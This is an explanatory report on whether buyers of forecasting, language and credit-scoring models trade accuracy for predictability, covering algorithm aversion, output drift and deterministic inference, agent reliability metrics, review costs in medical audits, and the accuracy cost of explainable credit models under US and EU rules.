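### When people prefer the less consistent forecaster

Some experiments are evidence against a general preference for predictability. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a better algorithm. They found that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, this happened even in a task where the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the algorithm. The aversion is not universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people relied more on advice from an algorithm than on the same kind of advice from a person.

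A manager who rejects an algorithm in favour of a colleague is usually choosing the less consistent of the two, so algorithm aversion is different from a demand for predictability. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, argue that this inconsistency is part of the colleague's appeal. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, they found that people care a great deal about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one, and much less about the difference between a bad forecast and a worse one.

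Suppose one forecaster is always off by 5 units, while another is exactly right half the time and off by 12 the other half. The second has the larger average error, 6. But if someone's displeasure equals the square root of the error, the first forecaster causes 2.24 units of displeasure each time and the second causes 1.73 on average. That person will choose the second forecaster, even though it is less accurate on average and less consistent.

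In one experiment described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, participants paid more for a forecasting model with a better chance of being perfect than for others with the same average performance and expected earnings. In another, participants chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. They chose their own more often as the outcome became harder to predict, even when they recognized that the algorithm did better on average. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, found that people also prioritized being exactly right in 16 further studies, some with money at stake.

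By contrast, *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, a representative study, found no sign of diminishing sensitivity to error in any of three areas of use. Both results could be right, because the participants in this study said how many errors they would accept from an algorithm, while Dietvorst's studies concern how far off a single forecast is.

If Dietvorst and Bharti are right, some buyers will undervalue consistency, but they may still value knowing in advance when a forecaster will fail. A forecaster who is exactly right half the time is very useful to someone who can tell beforehand which forecasts will be right. An organization can also use its accounts to correct its judgment. For example, a retailer whose storage costs rise with every unsold item will eventually notice that the forecaster with the larger average error is costing it more.

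### How knowing an AI's errors raises joint performance

People in the experiments on explanation may simply have liked predictability, but workers' earnings depended on it in the sorting game that Bansal and colleagues used to study updates. The game paid four cents for accepting a right answer and deducted 16 for accepting a wrong one, so accepting an answer made money on average only if it had more than an 80% chance of being right. A worker who accepted every answer from an AI that was 80% accurate would therefore earn nothing on average.

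Suppose 20 of every 100 objects are blue squares, and the AI gets all of those wrong and everything else right. A worker who has noticed this handles the blue squares herself, for no gain, and accepts the AI's other 80 answers. She earns $3.20, all of it because she knows where the AI fails.

The developer now installs a version that is 85% accurate. The worker's earnings depend on which 15 objects it gets wrong and whether she knows which ones they are.

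| AI | What the worker knows | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, wrong on 20 blue squares | Its errors | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| New, wrong on 15 of the blue squares | Only the old errors | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| New, wrong on 15 red circles | Only the old errors | 65 | 15 | $0.20 |
| New, wrong on 15 red circles | The new errors | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |

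If the new version's errors are all among the blue squares, the worker loses nothing by continuing to do those herself. If the errors have moved to the red circles, she still does the blue squares herself, which no longer helps, and accepts 15 wrong answers, so she earns $3.00 less with the better AI.

Once she has learned the new pattern, she earns 20 cents more per 100 objects than she did with the old AI. She must then sort 15 objects to make up for each one she sorted before learning it. The upgrade still pays in the long run, but if the vendor changes the model often enough, she may never recover her losses. The size of the loss also depends on how much an error costs. If a wrong answer cost only four cents, the same change would reduce her earnings from $3.20 to $2.00.

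When developers update a model, they can avoid many new errors by adding a penalty during training for errors on cases that the old model got right. Bansal and colleagues tested this on data about reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk. They could remove some of the new errors with little loss of accuracy, but removing most of them made the model noticeably less accurate.

Even when an AI is never updated, the pattern of its errors matters. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used the same game to show that people can do better with one AI than with another that is equally accurate. Workers scored higher when one simple rule, such as "red and square", described the errors than when two rules were needed. They could also learn a rule that held only most of the time, as long as the AI never failed outside it. When the AI also failed on 15% of the objects outside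 the rule, the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to 50%. But accepting an answer outside the rule was then worth only one cent on average instead of four, so workers also had less to gain from learning the rule. Each version had 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players, which may also have removed people who found the rule hard to learn. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), few studies since have compared patterns of error.

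It is harder to show that a developer should give up accuracy to make an AI a better partner. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, argue that "predictable performance may be worth a slight sacrifice in AI accuracy". They tested this with a simulated user. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one costs β. The user is right with probability a when she does the task herself, and the effort costs her λ. If the AI's stated confidence is c, accepting its answer is worth c − (1 − c)β, while doing the task is worth a − (1 − a)β − λ. She should therefore accept whenever

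c ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

In the researchers' main test, the user was always right when she decided for herself. The payoff included a penalty of 0.5 for her effort and 1 for a wrong decision, so she accepted any answer in which the AI had at least 75% confidence. The AI's accuracy on less confident answers did not affect the result, because she handled those cases herself. The researchers therefore trained models to maximize the joint payoff instead of accuracy.

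This worked on most of the datasets when measured by expected payoff, which rises with the confidence a model places in the right answer. But the payoff from the actual decisions fell on all four real datasets, two of which covered credit, one reoffending and one hospital deaths. With a simple model of hospital deaths, for example, it fell from 0.800 to 0.765 per case.

With the new models, the user earned 0.5 per case on one of the credit datasets and on the reoffending dataset, exactly what she would earn by ignoring the AI and doing everything herself. The training had apparently lowered the models' confidence so much that she never accepted their answers. Clear gains in actual payoff appeared only on artificial data. When the researchers simplified the real datasets to two features and searched for the best possible model, they found improvements of less than 0.01 per case for hospital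 deaths and reoffending.

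## Tests of consistency and reliability in language models

A buyer has to trade capability for predictability only if more capable models are harder to predict. The most direct evidence that they are comes from *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025), in which two IBM researchers repeatedly gave five language models the same financial tasks and counted how often the output was identical. Two small models produced identical output every time, and the largest model rarely did. The researchers advise banks to use small models for regulated work and keep larger ones for experiments.

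The models had three tasks: answering questions about the annual reports of three large banks, turning a question into a database query, and writing a client summary in a fixed format. Each model did each task 16 times with random word choice switched off and 16 times with a little randomness, for 480 runs in all. The table shows the share of identical outputs with randomness off. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

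| Model | Questions on annual reports | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Chance can't explain the difference between 16 identical outputs in 16 runs and two in 16. But there was only one model of the largest size, GPT-OSS-120B, so its result could come from something other than size. It is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, and small numerical differences can grow more over a long piece of working. It also produced identical database queries more often with some randomness (31%) than with none (12.5%). That would be strange if size were the cause, though it may be a fluke of having only 16 runs.

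The rest of the table is weak evidence of a trend. Llama-3.3-70B gave 12 identical answers out of 16 on the annual reports, compared with 16 for the small models. Under the statistical test Khatchadourian and Franco use, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. There was no gap on the other two tasks, so a bank that wanted database queries could have used a model nearly ten times larger without losing consistency.

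The study also doesn't show what a bank would give up by choosing a small model. Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge that they measured repeatability, not correctness.

IBM makes Granite-3-8B, and four of the five models ran on IBM's cloud. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B did just as well on a local machine, so the result for small models doesn't depend on IBM's product. The advice to buy small models still suits IBM, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the test with more large models.

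Khatchadourian and Franco go further and call the variation at this scale "an emergent property of model architecture". That claim is very hard to reconcile with the fix by Thinking Machines, which removed the variation without changing the model. That model had 235 billion parameters, almost twice as many as GPT-OSS-120B.

### How a rounding difference becomes a different answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score. At the "temperature zero" setting, it always picks the token with the highest score rather than choosing at random, so the same request should produce the same text every time.

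The scores can vary slightly because chips round their results. Suppose a chip kept only three digits. If it added 0.4 to 100 and then added another 0.4, it would get 100, because 100.4 rounds down both times. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and 100.8 rounds up to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but their results can still vary when the batch size changes the order in which they add numbers.

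Most of these differences are too small to matter, but they can change which token the model picks when two have nearly equal scores. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) traced one case to the 280th step of an answer, where one token's score moved from 24.625 to 24.5 and another token overtook it. After such a change, the model continues from a different text. Before Thinking Machines made its repair, its 1,000 answers about the physicist Richard Feynman were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

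Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found the same pattern when they ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two answers to each request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but once they differed, they rarely matched again for long. This probably explains why database queries were so stable in the IBM study. A query is short and there are few ways to write it, so near ties are rare.

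Many of the differences are harmless. For example, one answer may say that Feynman was born in Queens and another that he was born in New York City, and both are correct. Other differences would matter to a business. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests that required a model to call a piece of software, and two of the calls changed when only the other requests in the batch changed. That is only about 1%, but a company whose agent issues refunds would not want the amount to depend on how busy the server is.

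### What identical answers cost

The Thinking Machines fix keeps the order of addition constant, which slows the server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. On an 8B model, this mode was 34% slower than normal on average, compared with about 62% for the Thinking Machines version. LMSYS still recommended it mainly for debugging, and it didn't yet support the larger models built from many specialized parts.

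The slowdown can be much greater on a shared server. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together in SGLang, which normally produced 931 tokens a second. When one request needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower arithmetic, and output fell to 415 tokens a second. Zhao, Yang and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% with this kind of arithmetic on larger models in *CoRun* (2026).

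Three newer methods avoid most of this loss of speed. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text at full speed, then recheck it in fixed-size blocks. If a token doesn't match, the server resumes from that point. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Requests that don't have to be deterministic skip the check, so they lose little speed.

Zhao and colleagues keep the fast arithmetic and hold the batch size constant instead. Their server processes each new request on its own, then generates the answers in a batch that always has 256 places, filling the empty ones with dummy entries. In one measurement, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds without determinism, 88.4 with the fixed order of addition, and 32.6 with their method. The method wastes computation on a quiet server, where most of the places are empty.

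They tested it on three large models, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3. The test covered only 32 requests per model and at most eight tokens of each answer, far too few to have caught the difference in the Feynman answers. But they also compared the exact probability of each token, and the probabilities matched. This is a much stricter test than comparing the text, because rounding differences appear in the probabilities long before they change a word.

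Qi and colleagues fix the layout of the batch only for the requests that need it. On models of 4B to 14B, one version of their method took less than 1% longer than ordinary batching in PyTorch, a general-purpose toolkit. The other studies compare their methods with specialized server software, and the overhead may be higher against that baseline. Even so, the extra computing time needed for determinism has fallen quickly, and a bank that runs its own models can get determinism without choosing a weaker model.

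These methods guarantee the same answer only on the same hardware and software, with the same settings. If an examiner asks a bank to reproduce a decision from two years ago, the bank needs to have kept the whole system as it was, or at least a record of the original output.

The methods also have to run on the server, so a company that rents a model from its developer depends on the developer to offer a deterministic mode. If the best model comes without one, the company has to choose between that model and a weaker one that it can run itself. This conflict between capability and determinism comes from how developers sell their models. Gond and colleagues suggest that slower speed and extra maintenance may be why deterministic modes have mostly been used for debugging and testing.

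### Larger models and reliability

Determinism applies only to exact repeats of an input. If a customer asks for the same refund in different words, the model receives a new input and may make a different decision. Rabanser and colleagues also test for this. They use twelve metrics to measure four parts of an AI agent's reliability: consistency between runs; robustness to changes in wording or tools; predictability, which they define narrowly as whether an agent's confidence matches its success; and safety, which covers how often an agent breaks its rules and how much harm results.

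The metric for consistent outcomes is

C = (1/T) Σ (2p − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task. An agent that always completes a task, or never does, scores 1 on it. The score falls steeply in between. With five runs per task, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Even an agent that succeeded purely by coin toss would average 0.2, because some of its results would agree by luck. (This is the corrected formula. An earlier preprint of the paper contained a mistake in the calculation.)

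Robustness to wording is an agent's accuracy on reworded tasks divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent that completes 80% of the original tasks and 60% of the reworded ones scores 0.75.

Discrimination is the most useful metric for a buyer who wants to know which outputs to check. It is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success. A score of 0.5 means the agent's confidence doesn't help sort good outputs from bad ones. The insurer in the economic example preferred the less accurate System B because its flags sorted them well.

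Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks five times. Larger models generally had confidence that better matched their accuracy, handled changes better and broke fewer rules, but smaller models were often at least as consistent. The researchers suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways and so varies more in which one it uses. Across all models, agents tended to take the same kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order.

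A company could rank the same two models differently depending on which property it needs. A smaller model may be better if the company wants every refund handled in the same sequence of steps, so that an auditor can follow them easily, but a larger one is probably better if it needs to rely on the agent's stated confidence.

Newer models are not always better at telling their own successes from their failures. This ability, called discrimination, generally improved over time on the customer service tasks but did not improve noticeably on the general assistant tasks, where some of the most recent models did worse. Overall reliability rose only slightly over the 24 months the models cover, while accuracy rose much faster.

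The finding about consistency is less secure than the others. The researchers switched off random word choice where they could, but users can't do this with reasoning models, so those ran on their developers' default settings. Some of the variation in newer and larger models may therefore come from these settings. The settings can't have made much difference to overall reliability, because the reasoning models were generally more reliable than the models without reasoning. The customer service test was also small, with only 26 tasks left after the researchers dropped 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

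### Consistency when accuracy is close to 100%

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that better models will make it unnecessary, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. On simple questions, however, the newest models are now close enough to perfect to test the objection.

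*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions are grouped into 136 families of four. Questions in a family test the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Sixteen of the models were released after the researchers finished collecting questions in late July 2026.

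The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, which takes 16 right answers in a row. To estimate it, the researchers asked each question six times and calculated the chance that four of those six answers, picked at random, would all be right. That chance is 1 if all six were right, 1/3 if five were, and 1/15 if four were. They then multiplied the results for the four questions.

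On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. On the strict score they averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Kelly and colleagues treat the drop as a sign of unreliability, though it would be much larger if errors were spread evenly across questions. A model with a 97% chance of being right on every attempt, regardless of the question, would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The models' errors must therefore be concentrated in a small share of the families.

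A model that failed the same 3% of questions on every run and passed the rest would fail 12% of the families if no two of those questions were in the same family. It would score 88%, close to these models' average of 85.8%. That average is therefore weak evidence that they answer the same question differently from one run to the next. They may mostly be failing the same questions every time, which a buyer can plan for.

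The buyer would also have some idea of where to expect failures. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, while 58% of the questions included a picture. A company that uses a model only for text would probably see fewer of these errors, and one that uses it to read photographs would know where to add human checks.

On these questions, choosing a less capable model would be a bad way to get consistency. The lowest strict score among the models was 18.6%, even though that model could get almost every family right at least once in 16 attempts. The apparent conflict with Rabanser and colleagues arises because the two studies count different things. Rabanser and colleagues' outcome metric gives full marks to a model that fails a task every time, while Kelly and colleagues reward only repeated success. Most buyers want repeated success, where a more accurate model has a large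 advantage.

The questions are also harder for AI than ordinary simple questions, because the researchers kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Four people each answered the first question in every family and were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' result on a single try. Nobody asked the same person 16 times, so there is no human figure to compare with 85.8%.

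### Similar accuracy with different amounts of review

When two models are equally accurate, a buyer can get more predictability without giving up any capability by choosing the one whose errors are easier to find. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers.

Researchers tested 16 AI systems on 750 medical audits. In each audit, the system searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The researchers then looked for the cheapest rule for deciding which verdicts to send to a clinician so that the system and clinician together would reach a target accuracy. They chose the rule using one set of cases and tested it on another.

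GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases on its own, and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach 76% accuracy, a clinician had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's verdicts but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A hospital that chose GPT-5.4 for its higher accuracy would avoid three errors per 1,000 audits before review, but would pay for 96 more reviews.

The difference between the two systems is more informative than the amount of review each needed. If clinicians corrected every error they saw, reviewing a random 12% of GPT-5.4's verdicts would raise its accuracy from 72.8% to 76%. The share actually needed is much higher, partly because the test cases had to support the target statistically, which requires a margin above 76%, and it also depends on how reliable the reviewers are. A target of 76% is low for medical work, since almost a quarter of the audits would still be wrong.

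Chatrath and colleagues chose a striking pair from the 120 possible pairs of sixteen systems to illustrate their point. A typical pair with similar accuracy may differ by less. But even a much smaller difference could matter more to a hospital than 0.3 percentage points of accuracy, which could easily be due to chance with only 750 cases. The hospital would find this difference only by testing the systems on its own work, because a ranking by accuracy would show them as equal.

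### The invoice test

Teo (2026) claims in a World Economic Forum article, *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*, that the most capable model can be the least accurate. In the test Teo describes, AI agents corrected errors in supplier invoices. The most expensive configuration, which used the strongest reasoning model available, resolved 91% of invoices without human help. A budget configuration resolved 95%, and a mid-priced one resolved all of them.

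The article draws on a master's project by Teo and a co-author at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The company that sponsored the project asked not to be named. According to MIT's profile page, *Rui Yang Teo*, the project concerned accounts payable at a large healthcare company. It used only 44 test invoices. The expensive configuration failed on four, the budget one on two and the mid-priced one on none. If the expensive and mid-priced configurations were equally good, there would still be a one in eight chance that all four invoices on which they differed would favour the same configuration. Teo says the sample is small and the results are not a final ranking.

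All of the failures happened in the step where the agent decided whether two invoices were duplicates. This required weighing five competing rules. Teo reports that the strongest model hedged on borderline cases that a more limited model flagged. Hedging counted against the stronger model because the test invoices contained clearly defined errors. On real invoices, where some cases are ambiguous, a company might prefer a system that hesitates before it rejects a payment.

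Another result suggests that the parts of a system have to suit each other. Teo and his co-author kept the strongest reasoning model but paired it with a cheaper model to read the documents. The reasoning model then used about 68% more computing per invoice because it first had to clean up badly extracted text. A buyer who compared only the prices of the two document readers would have expected to save money and overlooked the extra computing.

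The invoice test is sometimes relevant to the choice between strong and weak models, but it is not an example of giving up capability for predictability. If the result holds up on more invoices, the mid-priced configuration is both better at this task and cheaper, so a company would choose it even if it did not care about predictability.

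## Credit scoring: what explainable models cost on real loan data

Credit is one of the few fields in which researchers have used real outcomes to measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing a more predictable model. Lenders record who repaid, so anyone with access to those records can compare an explainable model with a complex one on the same loans. The explainable model is usually a scorecard.

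### How a scorecard produces a score and its reasons

A scorecard gives an applicant points for each of several characteristics and adds them up. The points come from logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the odds of repayment from past loans. With three characteristics, it assumes that

ln(odds) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

where the odds are the chance of repayment divided by the chance of default, each x describes one characteristic, and the b's are the weights that best fit the past loans. The lender then converts the result to a convenient scale. Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, built a scorecard with 16 variables for home-equity credit. On their scale, 500 points means odds of 50 to 1, and every 20 points more doubles the odds.

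Suppose a lender uses this scale, starts everyone at 400 points and requires 480 for approval. A score of 480 means the odds of repayment are 25 to 1, or about a 4% chance of default. An applicant uses 80% of her credit card limit, last missed a payment three years ago and has had her oldest account for 12 years. The table shows her points next to two averages.

| Characteristic | Her points | Average of applicants who just pass | Average of all applicants |
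|---|---|---|---|
| Card limit used: 80% | 10 | 27 | 30 |
| Last missed payment: three years ago | 25 | 33 | 48 |
| Oldest account: 12 years | 35 | 22 | 25 |
| Total, including the first 400 | 470 | 482 | 503 |

The lender refuses the applicant because her score is 10 points too low. To find the reasons, it can compare her with applicants who just pass. She is 17 points behind them on card use and 8 behind on missed payments, so card use is the main reason. If the lender compares her with all applicants instead, she is 20 points behind on card use and 23 behind on missed payments, so missed payments are the main reason. Both comparisons pick out the same two characteristics, but even a scorecard doesn't have a single correct ranking of reasons.

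She can also find out exactly what would change the decision. If using between 30% and 70% of her limit earns 25 points instead of 10, paying her card down to that range would raise her score to 485.

Gradient-boosted trees, the main alternative to logistic regression in credit, have no such table of points. A program builds a small decision tree, which sorts applicants into groups with a few yes-or-no questions and gives each group a rough estimate of risk. It builds a second tree to correct the errors of the first, a third to correct the errors that remain, and so on, then adds up the results. XGBoost, a widely used program of this kind, can build thousands of trees.

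The effect of one characteristic then depends on the others. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) gives the example of a recent missed payment, which may be a much weaker sign of trouble on a card the customer rarely uses than on one she uses often. Boosted trees can learn this pattern from the data. A scorecard assigns the same points in both cases unless its developers notice the pattern and add it by hand. Learning such patterns makes the trees more accurate, but it also means that no single number of points describes the effect of a missed payment.

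### What the rules ask for

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a US lender that refuses an application has to tell the applicant the principal reasons in an adverse action notice. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary describes both comparisons in the table and allows any other method with substantially similar results.

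This requirement doesn't specify a type of model, so a lender can use boosted trees if it can reliably identify the main factors behind each refusal. The CFPB issued a circular in 2022 on how the requirement applies to complex algorithms, but withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The requirement still stands because it comes from the Act and the regulation.

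Banks used to have a broader reason to keep their models simple. Guidance from 2011, known as SR 11-7, set out how they should validate and monitor them. According to FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research centre, banks were expected to check that a model relied on "conceptually sound" relationships in the data, which is much easier for a model with 16 variables than for one with thousands of decision trees.

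The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026, and two other bank regulators adopted it the same day. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that doesn't follow it will not face supervisory criticism, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the OCC, which regulates national banks. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. The new guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators plan to ask about separately.

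The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Lenders and their suppliers will have to document these systems, keep logs and arrange human oversight, among other duties. An amendment postponed those duties to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. The EU's data protection law already gives people the right to contest some fully automated decisions and to have a person intervene.

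The strictest European demand for simple models concerns how banks calculate the capital they must hold. Large banks can base this calculation on their own estimates of default risk, but only if their models meet supervisors' standards. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) cites advice from the European Banking Authority that these models should not have too many variables, or use complex methods where simpler ones give similar results. It also cites estimates that machine learning could reduce required capital by 12.4% to 17%.

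### The cost on a trade insurer's loans

One backtest measured the cost of explainability in money. It used a large trade credit insurer's data on one-year credit exposures to European companies, averaging about 55,000 exposures in each test year from 2020 to 2022. The researchers trained about a dozen types of model, mainly on 2019 data. They dropped three that could not sort borrowers into as many risk grades as the European Central Bank requires.

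They then simulated lending €100 to every company that a model rated as safe enough. If a company repaid, the lender earned a margin of 0.5% plus a premium equal to the company's predicted risk of default. If a company defaulted, the lender lost 45% of what it was owed.

The best black-box model, a neural network, earned 15 to 20 basis points (0.15% to 0.20%) a year more than the best inherently explainable model. A lender with €1 billion in loans would therefore give up €1.5 million to €2 million a year for explainability. That is large compared with the roughly €5 million a year from the 0.5% margin on those loans, which has to cover staff and capital. A lender with €50 million in loans would give up €75,000 to €100,000 a year, which might not cover the salary of one specialist to maintain the neural network.

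The explainable model in this comparison was not a scorecard. It was a newer type called a generalized additive model, which replaces each weight with a curve:

ln(odds) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃)

The curve for card use, for example, can stay flat up to 60% of the limit and then drop steeply. The score is still a sum with one term for each characteristic, so the lender can find the reasons for a refusal as it would with a scorecard. The neural network's lead over logistic regression was 25 to 30 basis points. On €1 billion in loans, about €1 million of a scorecard's yearly cost therefore came from using an old method, and the lender could recover it without giving up explainability.

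The rest of the gap is doubtful because it depends entirely on the neural network. The cost fell to zero when the explainable models were compared only with tree-based ones such as XGBoost. The network also ranked borrowers by risk worse than most of the other models, even though it earned the most.

Pricing may explain this odd result. Each model set its own interest rates, and the simulation assumed borrowers would accept them. A model that overestimated a company's risk could therefore earn more from the same loan than an accurate model. The researchers capped the premium to limit this effect, but that doesn't remove it. In a real market, some of the overcharged companies would borrow elsewhere. The test years also fell during the COVID-19 pandemic and its aftermath, and all the data came from one insurer.

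### The cost in US consumer credit

The gap is clearer in a larger FinRegLab study of US consumers, *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025). Zhao and Cochran started from the records of 750,266 people who opened a new credit account in 2018 or 2019. They built models with logistic regression and with XGBoost, then checked the predictions against what happened in the first 12 months.

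The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5. On credit bureau data, logistic regression scored 0.8653 and XGBoost 0.8831. Adding data on people's bank accounts, such as income and spending, raised the logistic regression's score by only 0.0029, about a sixth of the gain from switching to XGBoost.

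The table shows what would happen if a lender approved everyone whose predicted risk of default was below a given limit. The last two columns show, for each model, the share of eventual defaulters the lender would have approved.

| Risk limit | Approved, logistic regression | Approved, XGBoost | Defaulters approved, logistic regression | Defaulters approved, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 65.2% | 67.7% | 12.4% | 11.2% |
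| 5% | 74.9% | 76.0% | 22.0% | 18.9% |
| 7% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 31.8% | 27.2% |

A cautious lender with a 3% limit would approve about 2,500 more people per 100,000 with XGBoost, yet lend to fewer who later defaulted. A lender with a 7% limit would approve almost the same number of people but avoid about one in seven of the bad loans.

Keeping a scorecard therefore harms some applicants as well as the lender. Among people with recent payment problems, the cautious lender would approve 8.5% with logistic regression and 13.1% with XGBoost. A lender that considers only its own profit would count the interest it loses by turning away creditworthy people, but it has little reason to count the harm to them.

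Everyone in the data had obtained credit from at least one lender, so the study can't show how the models would treat people whom every lender refuses. The researchers also gave XGBoost many variables to make it as accurate as possible, while some lenders use far fewer. Two large banks, JPMorgan Chase and Capital One, funded the study.

More importantly, the only explainable model they tested was logistic regression. Their figures are good evidence of what a lender gives up by keeping an old method, but they don't show what it gives up by requiring explainability, which could be much less if a newer explainable model did nearly as well as XGBoost.

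### Transparent models that narrow the gap

Schwartz and colleagues made that comparison on loans from Lending Club, a US platform where individuals lent to one another. They trained three models on loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on loans from roughly the next three years. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.6653 and XGBoost 0.6687. An explainable boosting machine, a generalized additive model that learns its curves from small trees, had the highest, 0.6744.

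The explainable model kept its lead when the researchers cut the number of variables from 87 to 20, and they found little benefit in using more than ten. They chose the variables by training the black-box model and checking which ones most affected its predictions. With this method, a bank can benefit from a complex model during development without using it to decide on loans.

The models were not tuned extensively, so a better-tuned XGBoost might have scored highest. All three scores were also much lower than in FinRegLab's data, which suggests that the Lending Club records contained less information for a complex model to use. Still, the results agree with the insurer's data, where explainable models matched the tree-based ones. On the credit card files that Blattner, Nelson and Spiess used, ordinary linear regression with all the variables also performed nearly as well as the complex model.

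Lenders can also keep boosted trees but add monotonicity constraints, which force the model's estimate to move in only one direction as a given characteristic increases. For example, using less of a card limit could then never lower an applicant's score if everything else stayed the same. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, compared constrained and unconstrained boosted trees on five public datasets. The constraints reduced AUC by roughly zero to 2.9%. The loss was typically below 0.2% on large datasets and around 2% to 3% on smaller ones with many constraints.

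For a model with an AUC of 0.88, a loss of 0.2% is less than 0.002, or about a tenth of XGBoost's lead over logistic regression in FinRegLab's study. But a loss of 2.9% would exceed the whole lead. A large bank can probably adopt these constraints with little loss of accuracy, while a small lender with few past loans may do as well with a scorecard.

The constraint makes the model more predictable in a way applicants can use. Without it, an applicant whose notice gives "number of credit lines" as a reason can't tell whether to open an account or close one. However, some real patterns change direction, and a constrained model can't fully capture them. For example, FinRegLab notes that people who use an average share of their credit may be safer than both those who use almost none and those who use nearly all of it.

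Some of these models are easier to explain than others. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, a 2021 review with contributors from a lender and several software firms, puts constrained boosted trees among the models that only technical specialists can interpret. It places explainable boosting machines between those and the simple rule lists that a lawyer or manager could read. How much accuracy a lender gives up for explainability therefore depends on who has to understand the model. The loss may be close to zero if that person is a data scientist, and higher if a loan officer has to work through a decision by hand.

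### Explaining a complex model after the fact

A lender can also keep the complex model and use a separate tool, called a post-hoc explanation tool, to work out which characteristics drove each decision. Many of these tools calculate Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing a total among several contributors.

Suppose a boosted-tree model scores an applicant 35 points below a typical one. Her high card use alone would lower her score by 10 points and her missed payment alone by 5, but the model subtracts another 20 for the combination. If the tool adds card use first, it attributes 10 points to card use and 25 to the missed payment. If it adds the missed payment first, it attributes 5 points to the missed payment and 30 to card use. Each factor's Shapley value is its average over the two orders, which is 20 points for card use and 15 for the missed payment.

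This is enough for an adverse action notice, which needs only the main factors, but it is less useful to an applicant who wants to know what to do. If she paid down her card, she would regain 30 points, not 20, because the penalty for the combination would disappear too. With a scorecard, she would regain exactly the points listed for card use.

The tools also vary in quality. FinRegLab tested several with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, both then at Stanford. In one check, they changed the characteristics that a tool had identified as important and measured how far the applicant's score moved. FinRegLab reports that many tools based on Shapley values performed well and some others did not. According to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting*, seven technology companies took part in the research, and JPMorgan Chase helped fund the wider project.

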